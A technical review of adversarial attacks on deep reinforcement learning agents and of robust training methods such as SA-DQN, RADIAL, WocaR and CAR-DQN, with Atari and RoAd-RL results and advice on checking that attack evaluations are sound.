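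Adding steps to PGD should never weaken it, because a longer run can keep the best point from a shorter one. But Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier point had changed the label and the last one hadn't. Once the code keeps the best point, the evaluator can double the number of steps, with the step size fixed, until the loss and the flip rate on saved observations stop rising. Pintor and colleagues consider an attack unfinished if at least 1% of its total improvement came in the last ten steps. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks on images with a budget of 8/255 generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level, and that larger budgets need more. The ten steps common in attacks on agents may be enough at 1/255, but this needs checking for each agent.

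A huge ε should reduce the return to the lowest value the agent's available actions can produce. Carlini and colleagues note that ε = 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The same budget lets an attacker show an Atari agent nothing but grey frames. An agent without memory that always takes its top-scoring action would then repeat one action for the whole game. The evaluator can measure the resulting return without computing gradients. If a gradient attack at ε = 0.5 leaves the agent with a higher return than the grey frames do, the attack is performing badly.

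A curve that stays flat or rises as ε grows is a warning sign at smaller budgets too. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a RADIAL-trained DQN agent on BankHeist, and it scored 896 both without an attack and under PGD at ε = 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. The agent had been trained to resist such perturbations, so it may really be robust to them. Raising ε until the score falls would show that the attack can harm this agent.

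Gradient attacks should do more damage than random noise of the same size. The noise should move every feature by +ε or −ε at random, because noise drawn uniformly between those limits moves each feature only half as far on average as FGSM does. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent that controlled the Walker2d robot. The agent's return was 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 under random noise and 4,589 under an attack that followed the gradient of a value estimate learned during training. The gradient attack did no more damage than the noise, but the agent was not robust. Robust Sarsa, an attack that trains its own value network, cut the return to 914.

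Noise can also test individual observations. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random perturbations within the budget. If any of them changes the action where PGD didn't, PGD missed a successful perturbation. This test is demanding for an agent that observes eight numbers but weak for an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs.

White-box attacks should beat transferred attacks and attacks that use no gradients, since a white-box attacker can use those methods too. Huang and colleagues found this order when they transferred attacks between game-playing agents. The reverse order suggests gradient masking. For example, on one image classifier that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32% and FAB had no effect.

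*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spiking Q-learning* (2022) reports that a spiking DQN lost less of its score than an ordinary DQN under an iterated attack based on FGSM. The spiking agent may be more robust, or its gradients may be less useful to the attacker, because spiking units send all-or-nothing pulses that have no useful derivative and software has to substitute an approximate one. Computing perturbations on the ordinary DQN and applying them to the spiking agent would help distinguish these explanations.

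Different random starts and different losses should give similar results on saved observations. Carlini and colleagues say that at least ten starts have proved effective. If only one start in ten changes an action, the search is probably getting stuck, and more starts may find more changes. Results can differ greatly between losses. In Croce and Hein's tests, one classifier kept 89% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the targeted ratio loss. On whole episodes, some disagreement between losses is normal, because a loss that targets the worst action will produce different mistakes from one that targets any action other than the original.

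Finally, the evaluator should report the share of observations where the whole gradient is exactly zero and the share of individual gradient entries that are exactly zero. Pintor and colleagues treat an entirely zero gradient as an automatic sign of failure. Croce and Hein found almost all entries to be zero in one classifier, which had 80% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 41% with the targeted ratio loss. Some zero entries are harmless, since a network may ignore part of the screen. But a much higher share of zeros in one agent than in another is a reason to distrust a comparison based on the loss that produced those gradients.

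### The lowest result over a fixed set of attacks

Even after these tests, different attacks may work best on different agents. The fairest simple score is an agent's average return under whichever attack in a fixed set lowers it most. Apart from sampling error, this score is the tightest upper bound on the agent's worst-case return that the attacks provide. Fixing the set in advance means every agent faces the same attacks, although the evaluator should still tune step sizes separately for each agent.

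For discrete-action agents, a reasonable set would include:

- PGD with the margin loss, from ten random starts;
- targeted PGD for every alternative action, choosing the successful change whose action has the lowest Q-value;
- perturbations transferred from a second network trained the same way;
- a search that uses no gradients;
- random noise, and no attack at all.

Including "no attack" keeps a failed attack from raising the reported score above the clean return. The gradient-free search takes the most compute. Square Attack uses 5,000 queries per image in AutoAttack, which would come to 250 million queries for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. An evaluator could use fewer queries, or run this search only on saved observations to check whether it finds successful attacks that PGD misses.

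For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend recording the most successful attack on each image separately, but taking the lowest return for each episode can exaggerate an agent's weakness. Suppose an agent scores 0 or 100 with equal probability, whatever the attacker does. Its average return is 50 under any attack. If two attacks are each run for one episode, both episodes score 100 only a quarter of the time, so the lower score averages 25. No attacker could bring the agent's average down to 25, because that would require knowing in advance how the chance events will turn out. The evaluator should therefore average each attack's returns over episodes, then take the lowest average.

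An attacker may still combine methods within an episode, as long as it uses only the information available at each step. For example, it could run every attack in the set at each step and apply the perturbation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. This combination counts as another attack, so the evaluation can include its average return with those of the others.

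A robustness score is only as reliable as the set of attacks used to measure it. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) describes a DQN agent trained with RADIAL that scored more than 10,000 points under earlier attacks with a perturbation budget of 3/255, but only about 1,000 under a new attack that used a trained attacker.

### Three odd results in RoAd-RL

RoAd-RL, a benchmark Mohan and colleagues published in 2026, shows how these tests apply to real results. It covers six agents, one for each combination of three algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) and two environments. In LunarLander, the agent observes eight numbers and tries to land a spacecraft. In Highway, it observes 25 numbers describing the traffic and drives a car. The DQN and PPO agents have discrete actions, and the SAC agents have continuous ones.

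Mohan and colleagues tested these six agents under FGSM, PGD, JSMA (which changes only the most influential features) and no attack. They ran each of these four conditions with each of seven defences and with no defence, which gives 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. They tested each configuration at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three evaluation seeds and 40 episodes per seed and budget, for a total of 115,200 episodes. The three seeds vary the episodes but not the training.

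The defences alter each observation before the agent receives it, for example by averaging the last three observations. RoAd-RL gives the attack code the policy but not the defence, so the attack computes its perturbation as if there were no defence. Averaging raised the LunarLander SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but an attacker who knew about it could adapt, perhaps by perturbing three consecutive observations in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues think tests against attackers who don't adapt are of very limited use.

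The scores are normalised areas, so 1 means no loss of return across the range of budgets. These are the results for the discrete-action agents without defences:

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

#### FGSM did more damage than PGD

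FGSM reduced the LunarLander DQN's area by about 21% and PGD reduced it by 15%, although PGD should be the stronger attack. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step is enough to move the observation into a region where the agent chooses a different action. This could explain why FGSM works, but not why PGD does less damage.

The step size is a likely explanation, though this is an inference from the settings and Mohan and colleagues don't propose it. By default, RoAd-RL's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10. A feature that starts from its clean value reaches the edge of the budget only if the sign of its gradient is the same at all ten steps. If the sign is positive at seven steps and negative at three, the feature ends up only 0.4ε from where it started. FGSM moves every feature with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. Increasing the number of steps wouldn't let PGD move a feature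 any further in total, because each step would shrink in proportion.

When PGD takes k steps of size ε/k, a random start, which RoAd-RL offers as an option, can make it harder to reach the edge of the allowed perturbation. A feature that starts at −0.5ε and moves steadily upwards only reaches +0.5ε. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses this step size, defining PGD as k applications of FGSM with size ε/k. Croce and Hein tried three fixed step sizes on image classifiers, ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and found that ε/4 most often gave the lowest accuracy.

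PGD may also have worked properly, finding perturbations that raised the loss more than FGSM's did but caused less harmful mistakes. In LunarLander, firing a side engine for one step may matter little, while failing to fire the main engine near the ground can cause a crash. Because a stronger attack on each decision doesn't necessarily lower the return more, FGSM beating PGD suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

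Chance could also contribute to the gap between the two attacks. If the agent's clean return was close to 273, its best average in training, that gap is about 15 points per episode. With a standard deviation of 100 between episodes, the standard error of the gap would be roughly 7 points. But FGSM also did more damage than PGD to the Highway DQN and left the LunarLander PPO with a lower score than PGD did, so chance is a less likely explanation.

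Running both attacks on the same saved observations would help settle the question. If FGSM reaches a higher loss, PGD's search has failed, and the evaluator should try 40 steps of ε/4 and keep the point with the highest loss. If PGD reaches a higher loss and changes more actions, the surrogate loss predicts the return poorly in this game. In both cases, 0.793 is the tighter of the two upper bounds on this agent's robustness.

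#### The PPO agent improved under attack

All three attacks raised the LunarLander PPO agent's score above 1, the score it would have had without an attack, so over this range of budgets they helped the agent. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. They explain that the agent was close to random, so small perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise before performance collapsed at larger budgets.

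The increase may look large mostly because the score divides by a small clean return. The PPO agent's best average in training was 122.5, but its clean return in the evaluation appears to have been much lower. With outlier clipping as a defence, it scored −16.6 under FGSM. If its clean return had been 122.5, it would have averaged about −2,030 points per episode, whereas the DQN averaged about −124 under the same defence and attack. If the PPO agent's clean return was about 20, its score of 1.428 under PGD is a gain of only 9 points. This is also an inference, which the raw returns could confirm. A fair comparison needs a PPO agent that can land the spacecraft reliably before the attack begins.

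#### Every result for one agent was exactly 1.000

The Highway PPO agent scored 1.000 in all 21 published combinations of attack and defence. Mohan and colleagues describe Highway as largely robust to attack but don't discuss this agent separately, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The agent may be robust, with margins too large for any perturbation of 0.05 to overcome. Its gradients may have vanished, so that the attacks left its observations unchanged, or it may choose nearly the same action whatever it observes. A software fault that kept altered observations from reaching the network would give the same scores.

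Vanished gradients alone can't easily explain the PPO agent's results with defences, because the defences change the observations without using gradients, for example by adding random noise or rounding each feature to one of 16 levels. They affected the other Highway agents, with scores as low as 0.911 for DQN and 0.153 for SAC. The PPO agent scored 1.000 every time, so its actions probably hardly changed, since even harmless changes of action would usually alter the return slightly. A near-constant policy fits this pattern well, and would be robust in the strict sense, but only because it ignores its observations.

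Two quick tests would narrow down the explanations. The evaluator could count how often the agent takes each action in clean episodes, then replace every observation with the same fixed one and measure the return. If the agent nearly always takes one action and its return stays the same, it is ignoring its observations. If its actions vary and the return falls, it is using them. The evaluator should then check what share of the gradients are zero and repeat the attack with the margin loss and larger budgets.

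## Experiments on agents trained to resist attack

Since 2017, researchers have looked for ways to train agents that play well and keep their return when attacked. Most of the work on discrete actions builds on DQN and uses the same four Atari games: Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner.

### Penalising changes of action

A DQN stores its past steps in a replay buffer. Each step consists of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. The DQN trains on random samples from the buffer. For each sample, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target y = r + γ × the highest Q-value in the next state.

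The earliest defence adds observations altered by an attack to the replay buffer, so that the network learns Q-values for them too. Kos and Song tried this on Atari in 2017, as did Behzadan and Munir. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting robustness as limited. One likely reason is that the network keeps changing, so a perturbation that fooled it when added to the buffer may not fool it later.

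RS-DQN, from the 2019 paper *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, splits the agent into two networks. One learns Q-values in the usual way. The other, called the student, chooses the actions and is trained to resist perturbations. With this split, robustness training interferes less with learning Q-values.

SA-DQN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps a single network and adds a penalty to its loss. Let a\* be the agent's action on the true observation s. The penalty is:

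max(m, −1), where m = the largest value, over all permitted s′, of [highest rival score at s′ − score of a\* at s′]

The quantity in square brackets is the margin loss, so the training minimises what a margin-loss attacker maximises. If the most damaging permitted observation gives scores of (9.6, 9.5, 5), the penalty is −0.1, and training continues to widen the lead. Once a\* leads by at least 1 on every permitted observation, the penalty stays at −1 and no longer affects training, which is why it is called a "hinge" penalty.

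The PGD version of SA-DQN may miss the most damaging observation and so underestimate the penalty, while the convex version overestimates it.

When two actions are worth almost the same, the required lead of 1 forces the network to raise the higher Q-value or lower the other, even if both were accurate. This lead is large because the researchers clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so it equals the biggest reward available in one step. Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN's Q-values during an episode of Freeway with the discounted reward the agent later collected, and found that the Q-values were consistently too high.

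Their own method, RADIAL, sets a required lead that depends on the actions. For each action, it calculates an interval that must contain the score under any permitted perturbation. For the action taken, a, and each alternative, y, it then computes:

- the cost of the mistake, D = Q(a) − Q(y), or zero if y is the better action;
- the overlap = the top of y's interval − the bottom of a's interval + D/2, or zero if this is negative.

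The penalty is the sum of D × overlap over the alternatives. RADIAL-DQN weights this penalty by 0.2 and the ordinary DQN loss by 0.8.

Suppose the Q-values are (10, 9, 5) and a perturbation could move each by up to 2. The first action's interval then starts at 8. The second action's interval ends at 11, and RADIAL requires a gap of 0.5 between the two, so the overlap is 11 − 8 + 0.5 = 3.5. RADIAL multiplies this by the difference in Q-values, which is 1, so the second action adds 3.5 to the penalty. The third action's interval ends at 7, so no permitted perturbation could make the agent choose it over the first. But RADIAL requires a gap of 2.5 here and the gap is only 1, so the third action adds 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. The largest part of the penalty therefore comes from the action that would reduce the agent's return the most.

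The size of the required gap matters a lot. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced D/2 with 0.75 × D, the RoadRunner agent's clean return fell from 44,495 to 4,870. On BankHeist, the same change produced the agent that scored 896 at every budget they tested. They think the requirement was so strict that these agents learned simple policies with lower rewards, which would explain why the attacks had no effect.

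### Training on worst-case values

Methods that only discourage changes of action ignore the consequences of those changes. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which runs close to a bomb. Both have the same return without an attack, but on the route near the bomb a single changed action can be disastrous. A more stable network would make that change less likely, but a policy that takes the other route would avoid the danger.

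Their method, WocaR, estimates the long-term cost of an attack while the agent trains. The DQN version uses three networks:

1. The first learns ordinary Q-values.
2. The second, the worst-attack critic, learns the value of each action if an attacker is active on every later step. Its target is r + γ × the lowest critic value among the actions that an attacker might trigger in the next state.
3. The third chooses the agent's actions. It trains towards a weighted mix of the first two networks' values, plus an SA-DQN penalty that counts for more in important states.

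WocaR trains its critic on the worst-case equation for V(s), with a network in place of a table. It uses score intervals like RADIAL's to decide which actions an attacker might trigger. These intervals can be loose, so the critic learns values at or below the true worst case. A state's importance is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, this difference is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. All three networks learn from the replay buffer, so WocaR needs no extra play to train an attacker.

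DQN training reduces the Bellman error, the gap between Q(s, a) and its target, on average over the sampled steps. Li and colleagues argue that an agent can have a small average error and still be fragile. Suppose a state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses correctly except in 500 intervals, each a millionth wide and spaced 0.002 apart. It makes mistakes in only 0.05% of states, but an attacker with a budget of 0.001 can reach one of those intervals from any state.

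They prove that there is an environment where this can happen however small the average error is, but not if the largest error is kept small. When the largest error is small, the vulnerable states in that environment occupy a strip only slightly wider than 2ε. The theorem is about errors measured against the ideal Q-values, and further results connect those errors to the Bellman error.

Nobody can compute the largest Bellman error over all Atari screens, so their method, CAR-DQN, approximates it:

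1. For each step sampled from the buffer, compute the usual target y.
2. Find the permitted change to the observation that moves Q(s′, a) furthest from y, and record that error as f. As with SA-DQN, this can use either PGD or a convex relaxation.
3. Weight each step in the sample in proportion to exp(f/λ), then add up the weighted errors.

With λ = 1 and errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, the weights are 0.16, 0.18 and 0.66, so the largest error gets most of the weight, but the other two still contribute.

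Li and colleagues tested how much CAR-DQN's weighting of errors matters. On RoadRunner, a DQN trained on the ordinary average error scored 43,795 in clean play and 0 under PGD at 1/255, while CAR-DQN scored 49,500 and 48,230. A version that weighted all errors equally, as DQN does, but computed each one from a perturbed observation still scored 36,760 under PGD. On this game, then, most of the robustness seems to come from training on perturbed observations, and less from concentrating on the largest errors. Using only the largest error in each sample cut the clean return to 25,160.

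*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, the 2025 extension, applies the idea to methods that learn action probabilities. It treats PPO's training as reducing an average distance between two sets of probabilities. The resulting method, CAR-PPO, replaces the average with an approximation of the largest distance.

### Results on four Atari games

The most useful comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who attacked all four kinds of robust DQN with the same 10-step PGD. Each agent started from the same ordinary DQN, trained for 6 million steps, and then had 4.5 million steps of robust training at budgets of up to 1/255. The figures are averages over 50 episodes, and those for SA-DQN and CAR-DQN are for the versions that use a convex relaxation.

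| Game | Agent | Clean return | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 |
| | RS-DQN\* | 19.7 | 18.1 | – | – |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | WocaR | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| | CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | RS-DQN\* | 32.9 | 32.5 | – | – |
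| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| | WocaR | 30.8 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 29.0 |
| | CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| | RS-DQN\* | 239 | 191 | – | – |
| | SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 |
| | RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,346 | 1,093 |
| | WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,323 | 1,094 |
| | CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,332 | 1,191 |
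| RoadRunner | DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | RS-DQN\* | 12,107 | 5,753 | – | – |
| | SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| | RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| | WocaR | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

\* These figures are not comparable with those in the other rows because they come from RS-DQN's own paper, which used a different PGD attack. Oikarinen and colleagues reprinted them because RS-DQN's developers had released no code.

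At 1/255, the budget used in training, PGD made the ordinary DQN fail in every game but barely affected the four robust agents that Li and colleagues tested. All four get the maximum score on Pong at this budget, so it can't be used to compare them. Their scores differ more at 3/255 and 5/255, but they weren't trained for budgets that large. On RoadRunner, for example, SA-DQN and RADIAL scored within about 1,000 points of each other at 1/255, but RADIAL scored more than seven times as much as SA-DQN at 5/255.

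CAR-DQN's lead over RADIAL on RoadRunner at 1/255 is less certain than the PGD result suggests. Under PGD, CAR-DQN scored 3,466 points more, with a 95% interval of about 500 to 6,400. Li and colleagues also used MinBest, their name for Huang and colleagues' attack on the probability of the best action. If each agent's score is its lower average from the two attacks, the lead shrinks to 1,536 points, with an interval of about −1,600 to 4,600. Both intervals account only for variation between episodes. Li and colleagues trained with five seeds for their learning curves, but the standard errors in these results don't measure variation between trained networks.

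At 5/255, MinBest reduced RADIAL's Pong score to 4.9, whereas PGD had left it at 21.0, and reduced its BankHeist score to 733. On RoadRunner, however, PGD lowered the scores of all four robust agents more than MinBest did. If we compare the agents by their lower score under the two attacks at 5/255, CAR-DQN did best on Pong and BankHeist, RADIAL did best on RoadRunner, and all four were within 1.4 points of each other on Freeway. So none of these methods is the most robust across all four games, even against two simple attacks.

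The versions trained with PGD were generally weaker. On Pong, both the PGD and convex versions of SA-DQN scored 21 at 1/255, but at 3/255 the PGD version scored −19.4 while the convex version still scored 21. On RoadRunner, the PGD version of SA-DQN fell from 33,380 to 20,482 at 1/255 and to 0 at 3/255. CAR-DQN trained with PGD did better on that game, scoring 49,700 in clean play, 43,286 at 1/255 and 25,740 at 3/255. These results fit the explanation that PGD underestimates the worst perturbation during training.

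### Results from different papers

Results for the same method can differ between papers even when the attack has the same name. The table shows the BankHeist returns that the developers of three methods reported for clean play and under 10-step PGD at 3/255.

| Agent | RADIAL's developers | WocaR's developers | CAR-DQN's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1,238 → 1,213 | 1,245 → 1,176 | 1,236 → 1,209 |
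| RADIAL | 1,350 → 1,348 | 1,178 → 1,176 | 1,342 → 1,346 |
| WocaR | – | 1,220 → 1,214 | 1,315 → 1,323 |

RADIAL has a higher clean return than SA-DQN in two of the papers and a lower one in the third. Li and colleagues note that WocaR's official code sets up the games differently, so they wrote their own version for their comparison. Liang and colleagues also trained for a different length of time, 6 million frames, and reported middling performers from a group of 30 agents. Comparing WocaR's 1,214 from its own paper with CAR-DQN's 1,332 would therefore include differences in game setup and selection rule as well as training method. Liang and colleagues report the same attacked return and spread, 1,176 ± 63, for SA-DQN and RADIAL, which may be a copying error.

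The papers also report different quantities after the "±". Liang and colleagues give the standard deviation across episodes, while the other two papers give the standard error of the mean. With 50 episodes, the standard deviation is about seven times larger, so the same results would look much noisier when reported that way.

The agents in these experiments see a single 84 × 84 frame, or 7,056 numbers, while Huang and colleagues' agents saw four frames. RADIAL-DQN, SA-DQN and CAR-DQN share a network design, but the A3C agents that Oikarinen and colleagues trained with RADIAL use the design with max-pooling. On RoadRunner at 5/255, RADIAL-A3C scored 31,545 under PGD, compared with 23,820 for RADIAL-DQN in the same study and 350 for an ordinary A3C agent. RADIAL clearly helped the A3C agent against this attack, but RADIAL-A3C's advantage over RADIAL-DQN could come from the algorithm, the pooling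 or the longer training.

### Whether robust training lowers the clean return

On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN, RADIAL, SA-DQN and WocaR all had higher clean returns than the ordinary DQN. But the robust agents had 4.5 million more steps of training, so this doesn't show that robustness improves play. On Freeway, SA-DQN scored lower than the ordinary DQN in clean play (30.0 against 33.9), despite its extra training.

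The drawback is easier to see when the perturbation budget used in training increases. Li and colleagues trained RADIAL and CAR-DQN on RoadRunner at three budgets, then attacked each agent with PGD at the budget it had trained for.

| Training budget | RADIAL, clean | RADIAL, PGD | CAR-DQN, clean | CAR-DQN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 49,398 | 49,456 |
| 3/255 | 34,656 | 35,082 | 47,348 | 43,578 |
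| 5/255 | 35,160 | 34,826 | 42,545 | 39,235 |

Both methods produced agents with lower clean returns when trained at the larger budgets. RADIAL lost about a quarter of its clean return at 3/255 and little or nothing more at 5/255, while CAR-DQN's clean return fell more gradually. Li and colleagues attribute RADIAL's larger drop to its loose score intervals and the extra gap it requires between them, which make its penalty stricter. This stricter penalty could also explain why RADIAL trained at 1/255 did better than CAR-DQN at attack budgets neither had trained for.

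Tests outside Atari suggest that robust training may reduce performance less in new situations. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of three ProcGen games, then tested them on levels drawn from each game's full range. The PPO version of RADIAL trains as if each good action had the lowest probability that a permitted perturbation could give it, and each bad action the highest. All the agents trained for 25 million steps, and each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes.

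| Game | Agent | Training levels, clean | Full range, clean | Full range, PGD at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | PPO | 30.20 | 26.09 | 8.51 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 28.03 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun | PPO | 8.31 | 6.65 | 3.36 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 7.12 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.69 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 6.59 | 3.85 | 3.59 |

RADIAL-PPO did worse than ordinary PPO on the training levels of all three games. On the full range of levels, the two had almost the same clean return in Fruitbot and CoinRun, and the gap in Jumper was much smaller than on the training levels. Ordinary PPO may have learned details of the training levels that didn't help on other levels. RADIAL-PPO's returns hardly changed at 5/255, five times its training budget, so the experiment doesn't show at what budget it fails. In Jumper, its advantage under attack was small because it already played poorly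 without an attack.

#### When the best policy is also the most robust

Clean return and robustness can conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state world, an attacker can reduce the best clean policy's return from 100 to 0. Li and colleagues argue that such conflicts are rare in complex tasks. Their argument depends on the consistency assumption that no permitted perturbation makes a state look like one with a different best action.

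Under this assumption, the optimal policy still picks the right action on every altered observation, so its attacked return equals its clean return. No policy has a higher clean return, and no policy's worst-case return can exceed its own clean return, so the optimal policy also has the highest possible worst-case return. The assumption fails in the three-state world because the attacker can show the agent a state that calls for the other action.

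To defend the assumption, Li and colleagues prove that it can fail only within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the ideal Q-values jump. They estimate the volume of this region at around ε^d, where d is the number of features, which would be extremely small for an Atari screen. That estimate suits isolated points better than boundaries. If the best action is "up" in one region and "down" in the next, and the Q-values change smoothly between them, the ties form a boundary. The volume within ε of a boundary shrinks in proportion to ε, much more slowly than ε^d. Volume is also an imperfect guide to risk, because an agent might spend much of its time near such boundaries.

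A mistake near a tie may do little harm, since the two actions have almost the same value. But an attacker who is still active can exploit one such mistake after another, as with the agent beside the cliff.

The 2025 extension makes the assumption part of the problem by defining a version of the state-adversarial Markov decision process in which the attacker may use only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. It proves the same result for this version and shows that, in smooth environments, repeated updates with CAR's equation bring the Q-values close to the ideal ones. The remaining error can be as large as 2γε/(1 − γ) times a constant that depends on the environment. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1/255, that is about 0.78 times the constant, which can itself be large.

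#### Why training may still miss that policy

These theorems show that a policy can be both optimal and robust, but not that training will find such a policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, which shares several authors with the CAR papers, examines this gap for policy-gradient methods by comparing ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker. Under the restricted attacker from the 2025 extension, both kinds of training have the same best possible policy.

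The main theorem shows that training against a nearly optimal attacker leads to a policy where the gradient is close to zero, so small adjustments no longer help. This policy may be far from the best one. The proof assumes that the gradients change smoothly and have limited noise, and that the estimated value function is strongly convex near the attacker's solution. A second result gives a small environment where robust training can stop at a robust policy whose margin above the minimum return is less than half that of ordinary training.

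The paper's larger experiments use simulated robots with continuous actions, so they are only indirect evidence about Atari agents. On HalfCheetah, the worst of six attacks reduced the ordinary agent's return from 5,048 to −213. The agent trained against an attacker had a return of 1,412 without an attack and 1,079 under its worst attack. On all four robots, robust training lowered the return without an attack by 32% to 72% but raised the return under the worst attack.

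The proposed explanation is that a strong attacker creates more points where training gets stuck. BARPO, the paper's alternative method, adjusts the attacker's strength during training to make these points easier to avoid, and it outperformed standard adversarial training. If the explanation is right, clean returns in the RoadRunner table may fall because training is harder at larger budgets, even if a policy exists that does well on both measures.

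### Changes outside the training budget

In work published between 2021 and 2023, Korkmaz objected more broadly that agents trained to resist small perturbations remain sensitive to other changes in the image. These include natural changes to the picture and low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the screen, unlike the fine speckle that gradient attacks often produce. Li and colleagues report that Korkmaz's 2023 experiments on Atari games included SA-DQN and RADIAL agents, and that the harmful directions did not depend on the policy. An attacker could therefore find them without computing the agent's gradients.

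The usual reply is that many of these changes exceed the budget the agents trained for. Making an image 10% brighter moves a mid-grey pixel by about 13 brightness levels, while the training budget is one level. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge. A person would barely notice either change, but both are far larger than 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Results from such changes therefore don't contradict the Atari results under PGD.

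The reply is correct, but it narrows what "robust" means. An engineer worried about a faulty camera might care more about changes in brightness or a shifted picture than about a one-level change chosen separately for each pixel. That engineer can't use the PGD results to decide between the agents. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their work addresses only one kind of robustness, and warn that the word may sound very convincing to non-experts. A claim such as "robust to PGD at 3/255 in the ℓ∞ norm on Pong" is much easier to interpret than "robust". To support a wider claim, an evaluator would need to test both agents on brightness changes and shifted pictures too, with limits on each chosen in advance.

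Korkmaz also found that robustly trained agents misjudge the values of actions other than the best one. This may happen because a penalty that forces action values apart can distort them, as the overestimates that Oikarinen and colleagues found in SA-DQN on Freeway suggest. The distortion doesn't directly lower the clean return, because the agent always takes the action with the highest value.

When an attack uses the agent's own Q-values to choose the most harmful action, and robust training has distorted those values, the attacker may pick a harmless action and the agent will look more robust than it is. As with PPO agents, the remedy is to train a separate Q-function for each agent, here using records of its play without attacks, with some random actions mixed in.

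## Attackers that are themselves trained

FGSM and PGD consider only the current observation, so they can cause many harmless changes to the agent's actions and miss the one change that would lead to disaster. Researchers first tried to fix this by choosing better moments to attack, and later by training the attacker with reinforcement learning.

### Choosing when to attack

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the strategically timed attack. If an attacker can choose whether to strike at each of L steps, there are 2^L possible schedules, far too many to search. Lin and colleagues used a simple rule instead. At each step, the attacker computes the agent's preference:

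c(s) = probability of the most likely action − probability of the least likely action

It attacks only if c(s) is at or above a threshold. For a DQN, the probabilities come from a softmax of the Q-values at temperature 1. The reasoning is that an agent with a strong preference is probably in a situation where its choice matters. In Pong, the agent's preference was strong as the ball approached the paddle. A perturbation at that moment made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while a perturbation at an earlier frame had no effect on the reward.

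Each attack pushed the agent towards its least likely action and could change any pixel by at most 0.007, or about 1.8 brightness levels. Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games, but not in Pong. As with Qu and colleagues' entropy threshold, the same cut-off can mean different things for the two algorithms. Plotting the return against the share of steps attacked, as Lin and colleagues did, removes much of this problem.

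The same paper describes an "enchanting attack", which plans ahead to lead the agent to a chosen state. A network predicts the frames that would follow each of 2,000 action sequences. The attacker keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to the target, samples new ones like them, and repeats. It then perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the next state. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the frames hard to predict. The targets were random states, so the experiment measured how well an attacker can steer an agent but not how much return the agent loses.

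### A greedy attacker and a planning attacker

A small invented example shows what planning adds. A delivery robot has two actions in each of three states, and the attacker's budget is large enough to trigger either one:

- **Fork:** the robot takes the bridge or the road.
- **Bridge:** going straight earns 10, and swerving into the river earns 0.
- **Road:** the robot earns 6 in either lane.

Without an attack, the robot takes the bridge, goes straight and earns 10.

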